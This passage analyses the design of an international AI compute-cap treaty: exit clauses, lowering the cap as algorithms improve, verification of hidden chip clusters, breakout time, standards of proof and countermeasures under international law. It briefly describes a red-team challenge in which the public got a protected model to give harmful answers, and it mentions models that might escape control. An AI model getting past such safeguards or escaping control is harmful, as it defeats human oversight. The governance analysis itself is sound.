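Finke surveyed the main precedents, from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change. Most of them limit weapons: the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and the convention against biological ones. The survey also covers the agreements that protect the ozone layer. None of these treaties defines the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and should end. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave before then. The nuclear and biological weapons treaties allow a party to withdraw, after giving notice, if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests.

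The words "if it decides" let the departing state judge its own reasons. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences since 1972. President Bush said the treaty made it harder to protect the country from terrorists and rogue states. No court or other body could rule on whether these threats counted as extraordinary events. The United States waited the required six months, left in June 2002, and began building interceptor silos in Alaska within days. Russia called the decision a mistake and declared itself free of START II, which had never entered into force.

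In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty after one day, although Article X requires three months' notice (Finke's appendix gives six). It had first announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the announcement in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and it now claimed that only that last day remained to run. Many parties have never accepted that the withdrawal was valid, and the United States still treats North Korea as violating the treaty. At a meeting of the parties in 2003, the chair kept the country's nameplate in his custody so that nobody would have to decide whether it was still a member. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

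In both cases the clause produced a public explanation, and in the American case also six months' warning. Neither clause allowed the remaining parties to stop the state from leaving. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes a little further by preventing a withdrawal from taking effect while the departing state is at war. An AI treaty could suspend withdrawals in other situations, for example while inspectors are investigating a suspected breach.

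### Conditions for ending the ban

An AI ban may also need a planned ending. Finke considers a compute cap agreed by China and the members of NATO, and asks what should have to happen before they raise it. The paper judges each possible condition by four criteria:

- accuracy, or whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper
- verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met
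- preservation of sovereignty, or whether a state that changes its mind has a way out
- precedent in earlier agreements

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. It also assumes that they cannot switch off each other's chips, so that a violator mainly risks its reputation. These are the grades:

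| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
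| A condition specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, but the reasons behind them are useful. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies that expect the ban to lapse can spend its last year preparing for larger training runs. If expiry depends on AI incidents, someone who wants the ban to continue could stage them. If the ban ends only when a global project includes a particular state, that state can keep the ban in force by refusing to join.

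Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, is graded highest for accuracy but is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers to ten questions. None succeeded on all ten, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed the cap too early.

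Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties themselves would have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the cap for two years or let it expire.

This might be the most that governments would sign, but it makes the cap negotiable by design. A party that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. A non-negotiable cap would have to continue by default until every party accepts the conditions for raising it. Finke objects that a state with no way to leave is more likely to cheat. This is a real drawback, especially when cheating is hard to detect.

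### Four months or twelve

Finke also allows a party to withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. This is meant for a case where a state outside the treaty, once far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the data centre. The notice period should leave the parties time to withdraw and stay ahead. Finke assumes that a run at the limit needs about as much computing power as a single American data centre contributes to a frontier run. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took around four months, so Finke sets the notice period at four. That falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

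This reasoning does not apply to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. On the earlier assumptions, 1,600 H100s would reach that cap in about a week. A government could install them in an existing building, so construction times for gigawatt sites are a poor guide to how much warning the parties would get.

The MIRI draft uses the usual language about extraordinary events, but Article XV requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and disarm during that time. Under supervision, the state must move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places abroad that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it can still face the coercive measures that the draft allows against any state building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

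Under an ordinary exit clause, B could give notice, wait, and then train above the cap without breaking any promise. Under the disarmament clause in Article XV, B would break the agreement before leaving it if its clusters were still running at the end of the twelfth month. The draft doesn't state that the withdrawal would then fail, which seems an oversight. It could provide that B remains a party until inspectors certify that disarmament is complete.

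No clause can make B carry out the work. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, chips that need regular approval from several states to keep running, and data centres in third countries that could seize them. These would take effect without B's cooperation, which would make them much harder to negotiate.

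The two proposals disagree about whether a state gains anything by building superintelligence first. Finke wants the parties to be able to leave the agreement so that they can stay ahead of a state outside it. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. If so, building it first has no value, and a state that leaves is as dangerous as one that never joined. A government unsure which view is right would probably want to be free to leave under Finke's clause while its rival was bound by MIRI's.

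The exit rule also affects the amendment rule. Suppose A and B need C's consent to raise the cap. If they can leave freely in four months, they can tell C to agree or lose the treaty. If they would lose most of their chips by leaving, the threat is much less credible.

### Why the number cannot be frozen

The prohibition can stay the same for decades, but its compute cap has to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of *r* each year, the cap must fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^24 / *r*^*t* FLOP after *t* years to hold capability constant.

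Estimates of *r* vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is about 2.7 times a year, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times, from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about 6 times but uses 3 in its own calculation. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates from 3 to 60.

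The table applies three of these rates to the cap. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would take to reach the lowered cap. They would take about two years to reach the original cap.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after one year (FLOP) | Cap after three years (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach the three-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|
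| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | About 27 days |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | About 3 days |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^18 | About 5 minutes |

If the parties freeze the cap at 10^24 FLOP and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, then after three years the cap would permit a model as capable as one that needs about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP today. A and B would have loosened the limit by more than if they had openly raised it to 10^26, without changing the treaty. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, a frozen cap would take just over four years to match the open increase.

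Lowering the cap also stops working eventually. If the cap fell by a factor of 6 each year, it would drop below 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval under the draft, after about two and a half years. The parties would then have to monitor smaller clusters as well. *The Closing Window* says that if one consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through computing power is probably no longer feasible.

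The historical rates may overstate what would happen under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 could come from two changes, the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scale, so progress might be slower under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft also bans research into more efficient training, though Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue. These are reasons to measure the rate before lowering the cap, but it is difficult to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute in different years and found that capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

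### Who may change the number

Somebody therefore needs the power to move the cap, and whoever has it can become the target of bargaining. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews how other proposals deal with this. One would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and another recommends revisions as often as every couple of months. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a cap loosens by a factor of 6 between annual meetings, but only by about a third between meetings held every two months.

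The MIRI draft gives the routine work to a technical body. Under Article XIII, the body may test models trained within the limits to learn what a given amount of compute can now produce, and it uses the results to propose new thresholds. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's Director-General may change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the version by Scher and colleagues, every Council member has a veto.

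Suppose a new training method cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold. The Director-General lowers the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. B has been planning a run of 5 × 10^23, so it withholds its approval, and on the thirty-first day the cap returns to 10^24. Either power can block both tightening and loosening, but the veto favours whoever wants a looser limit, because a fixed cap becomes more permissive each month as training methods improve.

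In the book's version, neither power could do this alone. The Council has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the Security Council. If it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep a lower cap, or to raise it over the objections of both Washington and Beijing. Neither government is likely to accept being overruled in this way. This version requires every party's consent to change the prohibition, but lets as few as six governments change the cap that puts it into effect.

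The draft by Scher and colleagues also allows exceptions without changing the number. The technical body can authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe. The Council can veto an exception, but if both its members want one, nobody else can stop it. The Council also appoints and can dismiss the Director-General.

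The ozone treaties offer a better model for separating the two decisions. Under the Montreal Protocol, adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds the parties that voted against it. The parties have used this procedure several times to bring deadlines forward. An AI treaty could let officials lower the cap in the same way and require a unanimous amendment to raise it.

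Alternatively, the cap could fall automatically, say by a factor of 3 each year, unless every party voted to stop it. B's veto would then keep the limit tightening. The schedule would sometimes be wrong. If the true factor were 6, for example, the cap would be eight times too high after three years. And if A and B were the treaty's only members, they could cancel the schedule whenever both wanted to.

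## Establishing a breach without a judge

A court settles what happened before it decides what to do about it. In the compute-cap example, nobody is assigned to establish the facts. If A secretly trains a model above the cap, B must find out and then persuade other governments, despite A's denials, that its evidence is good.

Arms-control specialists use the word verification for the methods by which one state gains confidence that another is keeping the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims that inspectors would have to check. For a compute cap they are roughly these:

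- A describes its declared training runs accurately
- the declared runs stay within the cap
- A's known data centres do nothing that A has not declared
- A has no hidden clusters of chips

A state that wants to cheat will pick the claim that inspectors check least well, so one weak check undermines the other three.

### What other states can see alone

B does not need A's permission to buy satellite images, intercept communications, recruit informants or study company accounts. It can also track the supply of chips. Only a handful of companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, make advanced chips, and C knows how much equipment it has sold to each of them. Together, B and C could estimate how many advanced chips exist and who ought to have them.

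Large data centres are hard to hide. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need about 125 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs a large grid connection and produces heat that infrared cameras can detect. But 1,600 chips, enough to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in about a week, need only about 2 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory might use. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, because a state could put a data centre underground or in a building that seems to have another purpose.

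For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, none of which looks big enough to matter. But the tracking has to be very accurate, because 1,600 chips are about 0.1 per cent of the H100s Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024 (1.5 to 2 million, according to one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite). Inspectors would also have to trace the chips that A bought before the agreement began.

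Intelligence agencies may detect violations that satellites miss, but they can rarely reveal how they did so. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile prohibited by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. The United States did not publicly name the missile until 2017, and NATO's foreign ministers did not jointly endorse the accusation until December 2018. Russia denied the accusation throughout.

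Against D, which never agreed to any inspection, A and B would have only these methods.

### What needs the monitored state's cooperation

B needs access to A's data centres, records or staff to learn what the chips it already knows about are doing. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and grouped the main methods into six layers. In principle, B could check all four claims using any one layer.

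| Layer | Does it need A's cooperation? | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips, which sign records of what the chips ran | Yes | Low, and may require new chips | Hackers have repeatedly beaten such features |
| Network taps, which log data passing between chips | Yes | Low, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Inspectors must be able to read the traffic |
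| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running declared work | Yes | Low, but engineers could add them to existing chips | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Mostly | High | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | High | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | No | High | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

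The third layer shows how a technical check would work. A's developer declares a training run and submits its code, data and intermediate results in a protected form. Inspectors rerun random segments on chips they trust and compare the results. Sensors also record how much power A's chips use, and the inspectors use this to estimate how much computing the chips did in total. If the declared runs account for nearly all of it, too little is left for a secret run. However, A might forge the records of a computation that never took place, and researchers don't yet have a complete set of tests to detect such forgeries.

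Baker and colleagues assume that A's government, chip makers, cloud companies and developers may all work together to deceive the inspectors. Ordinary hardware security rarely has to withstand such a coordinated effort, and it often fails against much weaker opponents. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's hardware after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, one leading line of research on verification devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024. Baker and colleagues see a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the first three layers until research advances substantially.

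Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, also assume a well-resourced state that wants to cheat. They think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the state let them in, whereas most other methods need years of research. The device they expect to be ready soonest, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, might take less than two years to design and test.

They also favour restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside, which is enough to answer users' questions but not to join a larger training run. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code. The restriction suits a high cap better than a low one, because 128 H100s alone would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months on the earlier assumptions.

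The methods that rely on people are ready now, and a big project involves many people who could report a breach. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Whistleblowers can also be paid. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

A state that controls its people closely can keep secrets for a long time. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons in the 1970s while running a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989. An AI project would need far fewer people, and fewer still as AI systems take over more of the research.

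### Small clusters and forbidden research

Baker and colleagues designed their layers to catch the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the cap in the example. A run at the cap could also go unnoticed among the ordinary work of a large data centre. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 2.6 × 10^26 operations a month, so a 10^24 run is 0.4 per cent of that. The sensors would have to be more accurate than this to reveal the run, and Baker and colleagues recommend them mainly where a small undeclared share is acceptable.

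A higher cap is therefore easier to verify, but it permits more dangerous models, and each reduction in the cap makes verification harder.

The MIRI draft also bans some research, which is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban and considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known and generally law-abiding company, and a rogue academic with few resources. The paper cites a study which found that developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

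Companies are the easiest of the three to watch. Inspectors could work in their offices full time, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI tools could screen their code for forbidden experiments. Inspectors could also review every large training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might still invent such a method on a few hidden chips, but it could not then apply the method at scale in the monitored data centres.

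A secret state project with its own data centre escapes all of this. Scher considers this the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence are probably the best ways to find such a project. Making the research a crime would also discourage people from taking part, though a government's own criminal law will not deter it from ordering the research. Scher guesses that total effort might fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

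Some companies would rather measure what models can do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and OpenAI has begun publishing its own figures. Unlike a fixed compute cap, such thresholds would not loosen as algorithms improve. But inspectors can test only models they know about, so the thresholds would do little against a secret breach. Inspectors would also need access to the model and a text its developer had not used in training.

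### Why the warning must come from the chips

The speed of a training run depends on how many useful operations each chip performs per second. The earlier examples assumed about 10^15 for an H100, but a developer who used more precise arithmetic and kept the chips less busy might get only 4 × 10^14. The table shows how long a run of 10^24 FLOP would take at each speed.

| H100s in the cluster | At 10^15 operations a second | At 4 × 10^14 operations a second |
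|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 2 years | About 5 years |
| 1,600 | About 7 days | About 18 days |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | About 3 days |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | About 7 hours |

Whichever speed is chosen, B has only days, or at most a few weeks, to act once A has gathered a few thousand chips.

The general condition concerns breakout time, which is the time between a state's decision to break the limit and the point at which others can no longer stop it. The limit can be protected only if

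detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time.

If A has to buy and install 1,600 chips, breakout time includes the months this takes. Suppose it takes six months and B notices missing chips after two. B then has about four months to persuade others and respond. If B notices nothing until the run begins, it has a week. If A already owns the chips openly and diverts them from permitted work, breakout time is a week, and B's best protection is to monitor those chips continuously.

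Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a run only after A has trained and copied the model gives no warning. He wants monitoring during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

Existing procedures are too slow. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state may not refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It can then take up to 108 hours to give them access, after which they may stay for up to 84. Even with the shortest notice, the whole process can take eight and a half days, and 1,600 chips could finish the run in seven. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right.

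### Who decides that a breach occurred

The simplest method is for each state to decide for itself whether another has breached the agreement. This is quick, and it is the default when a treaty sets no other procedure. But the accused state will reach the opposite conclusion, and other governments may believe whichever side they already prefer.

A technical body can give them something more neutral to rely on. In the book's version of the MIRI draft, Article VII lets such a body choose the inspection methods and judge whether they provide enough assurance. If they don't, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This means A loses the use of its chips if it can't satisfy the inspectors, even if nobody proves that it trained a forbidden model.

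Another common way to establish a breach is by a vote of governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, combines a vote with expert inspection. Its inspectors report what they find, and a board of 35 governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations. Iranian dissidents revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to one with twelve abstentions, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The four-year delay was tolerable because Iran was still far from having a bomb, but the same process would be far too slow for an AI training run that takes a week.

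A vote can be faster if the default favours action. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it within twelve hours. An AI agreement could treat a suspected breach the same way, with monitored chips shutting down unless a large majority objected.

Drafters can also make breaches easier to prove. A secret training run is hard to establish, but everyone can see that A has turned away an inspector, disconnected a camera or failed to account for 1,600 chips. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make such a refusal a violation in its own right. Other governments could then act on the refusal, which A can't plausibly deny, without waiting for proof of what it was hiding.

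Countries can bargain over the inspection rules themselves. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. Separate agreements make inspection methods easier to update, but a country could use its agreement to keep inspectors away from the sites that matter most.

None of these arrangements helps much if A and B relax the limit together. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other. That interest disappears once both want larger models. C would be better protected if it were a member and inspection reports went automatically to every member.

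### False alarms and missed breaches

Every inspection system misses some breaches and raises some false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that A is cheating in any given year. Inspectors detect cheating 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years. Over a thousand such years, A would cheat in 50, and the inspectors would catch it in 45 of them. They would also raise false alarms in about 47 of the 950 honest years. Slightly more than half of all alarms would therefore be false, even though the system sounds accurate.

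Acting on a false alarm can be disastrous. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying it had kept weapons of mass destruction, but a later search found no stockpiles. Tens of thousands of civilians died, and many governments became more sceptical of American intelligence. Falsely accusing A might also persuade it that compliance brings no benefit. But missing a breach could give A a lasting military advantage or, if MIRI is right about superintelligence, kill everyone.

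These two harms determine how much proof B should require. Let *F* be the harm from acting against an innocent A, *M* the harm from failing to act against a guilty one, and *q* the probability that A is guilty. B should act when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, B should act once guilt is more likely than not. If missing a breach is 99 times as harmful as acting against an innocent A, B should act once the probability of guilt exceeds 1 per cent.

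Governments that disagree about the danger of AI will disagree about how much proof of a breach is enough, even when they have the same evidence. A government that expects superintelligence to be fatal would act on a faint suspicion, while one that sees a large training run as ordinary commercial research would want near certainty. A low standard of proof also gives a pretext to any government that wants to attack a rival for other reasons.

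The standard of evidence can vary with the response, since a mild response has a low *F*. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of suspect clusters and finally partial penalties. B can ask a question on very weak evidence but should want much stronger evidence before imposing a penalty. However, if each step takes two days, A could finish its run before B reaches the last one.

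### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that August allowed underground tests.

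Daley argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientific finding. For example, suppose that the Soviet Union had 70 unexplained tremors a year, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have found at least one test about 20 per cent of the time, and seven about 42 per cent. A determined opponent of the treaty could have called either chance inadequate, and a supporter could have replied that even 20 per cent was too much risk for a government that feared being caught.

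People who oppose an agreement for other reasons can use real technical uncertainty to argue against it. Under a nuclear test ban, for example, a state could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters emphasised the difficulty and the risk of being caught. The muffling effect was real, but it did not determine what standard the treaty should meet.

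To verify a compute cap, the parties would have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. The IAEA has answered the same questions for nuclear material. It treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and for separated plutonium it aims to detect a diversion of that amount within a month. No comparable quantity exists for AI chips. Setting one would depend on how dangerous a model trained with 10^24 operations is, which the parties may also dispute.

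### Whether more assurance exposes more secrets

Inspection can also expose the secrets of the state that accepts it. To confirm that A's cluster stayed below the cap, B's inspectors may want to know how many chips it has, how A connects them and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly A can mobilise computing power, which sites do military work and how its best laboratory trains models. Daley argues that this produces a vicious circle in which fear of spying makes A restrict access, which leaves B in doubt. Politicians and officials in B then use the doubt to demand more access, which makes A more afraid.

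Better monitoring technology could make agreement less likely. The AI tools that help B find a forbidden run also help it draw conclusions from apparently harmless records, and B could keep those records until it has even better tools. A must therefore worry about everything B might one day infer from them.

Engineers have a partial solution. Baker and colleagues describe a shared computing room in which B supplies and guards the chips, while A controls everything that leaves. A's model and code go in, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, proposes a similar arrangement and estimates that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Daley also wants systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, but he regards them as unproven against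 a hostile state. The research he cites tested the idea on six limited tasks.

The parties could instead choose a rule that requires less information. If they limited how many chips each state may own, inspectors would have to look for hidden chips but would not need to know what the declared ones were doing. Inspectors also have no workload to check on a chip that is switched off. Such blunt rules are easier to verify, but they also stop medical research, commercial services and other harmless work.

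Daley's argument is also strongest in the situation he chose, where both countries keep racing and must only declare their largest training runs. Under a ban, the secrets of training larger models would be worth less, though a government that expected the ban to collapse would still protect them. Governments have also accepted serious exposure before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although the information could have helped an attacker.

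*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more pessimistic, arguing that some problems of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. It also finds no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This second objection would remain even if engineers solved every verification problem, and Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

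Governments could find out how much of their disagreement is technical before they negotiate a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley wants a much faster version for AI, starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises in which specialists measure what each method detects, how quickly it works and what information it reveals. If the specialists could reliably find 1,600 hidden chips but not 160, A and B would at least know which cap they could verify.

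## Reciprocal measures between the parties

Suppose inspectors find A's 1,600 hidden chips, and B concludes that A has trained a model above the cap. International law gives B several ways to respond on its own, even though no court will order A to stop.

| | Suspension | Countermeasure | Retorsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B does | Stops performing the agreement | Temporarily breaks a duty it owes to A | Does something unfriendly but lawful |
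| What A must have done first | Committed a material breach | Committed any breach of international law | Nothing |
| Example | B stops admitting A's inspectors | B freezes A's state assets despite a treaty protecting them | B stops selling A chips that no treaty promised |
| Risk if B is wrong about A | B has broken the agreement | B has broken the law | None in law |

B can use any of these measures quickly, but it is hard to find a response that harms A enough to matter and keeps the cap in force.

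### Suspending the agreement

Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to end the treaty or to suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without a legal ground or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The International Court of Justice treats Article 60 as largely a statement of customary law, which also binds states outside the Convention, such as the United States.

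Training above the cap clearly counts as a material breach, but lesser violations are harder to classify. In 1967, when governments were discussing the draft, Ceylon complained that it would often be difficult to determine whether a breach was "material", according to a compilation by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that works on international law. If A turns an inspector away from one building, B will call the breach material and A will call it a misunderstanding. The wording also doesn't clearly exclude small violations of essential provisions, so B might claim the right to end the agreement because a run exceeded the cap by 1 per cent. Drafters can avoid both arguments by listing the violations that count as material.

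The agreement should list preparations for a violation as breaches. In the dispute over the Danube dams, Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending its treaty with Czechoslovakia, which was building works to divert the river. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it actually diverted the water that October. By the same reasoning, if an agreement set only a cap, one party could not suspend it while the other was still gathering chips. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by limiting the size of unmonitored clusters, so a party would be in breach as soon as it secretly assembled a cluster above the limit.

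If the agreement has forty members, the other thirty-nine can suspend or end it by unanimous decision. A member that the breach specially affects can suspend it towards A alone. Where a treaty is such that one party's material breach radically changes every party's position, any innocent member may suspend the whole treaty for itself without asking the others. This rule was written with disarmament treaties in mind, and a compute cap is a similar bargain, since each member gives up large training runs only because the rest do. Article 42 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains a parallel test, under which each of these members counts as an injured state and may therefore take countermeasures.

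The rule is fair to each member because nobody has to keep a promise once doing so becomes dangerous. But one forbidden run by A could release thirty-nine governments from the cap, including in their dealings with one another.

### The conditions on countermeasures

A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force. B withholds something it owes A, such as market access or the use of a port, until A complies. Chatham House describes the injured state's right to do this as generally accepted customary law. The International Law Commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, sets out the conditions:

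- B must aim to make A stop and repair the damage, and may not simply punish it.
- B must first call on A to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights without notice.
- The measure must be proportionate.
- B should choose a measure that it can reverse, as far as possible, and must end it once A has complied.
- B may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or breach a peremptory norm.

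The exception for urgent steps matters most for a compute cap, because A could finish its run while B waits for an answer. The Commission gives the example of freezing a state's assets before it can withdraw them from the injured state's banks. B can also send the demand and the announcement on the same day.

If A turns out to be innocent, B's countermeasure is itself a breach, even if B sincerely believed its intelligence. Retorsion carries no such risk, so B could delay a discretionary shipment of chips on mere suspicion.

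Two cases described in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* show how loosely tribunals have measured proportionality. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. In response, the United States moved to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which would have cost the French side more. The arbitrators accepted this because they also weighed the principle at stake for American aviation policy. In the Danube case, Hungary broke the treaty first, but the International Court of Justice still held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

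B could therefore argue that a forbidden training run puts far more at stake than its commercial value. A would reply that the run was an ordinary research project and had injured nobody. Neither case shows how to value a small increase in the risk of a catastrophe.

### Answering one training run with another

B's most obvious response is to train a model of the same size. In most trade disputes, responding in kind is crude but tolerable, because a government that answers a tariff with its own can lower it later. Here, it produces a second forbidden model. If the cap exists because such models might escape control, B's response roughly doubles the danger for everyone, including the members that complied. B also can't reverse its response because, like A, it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of its model.

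International law gives only partial support to a response in kind. The International Law Commission thinks a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach. But if A exceeds the cap and B responds by exceeding it too, the countermeasure excuses B only towards A. In a forty-member agreement, B also owes compliance with the cap to the other members, and A's breach does not by itself excuse B for breaking its promise to them. B would have to suspend the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties instead.

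The United States suspended the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces in February 2019, in its dispute with Russia over a banned missile, and withdrew in August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Russia had not returned to compliance, and the treaty no longer bound either country.

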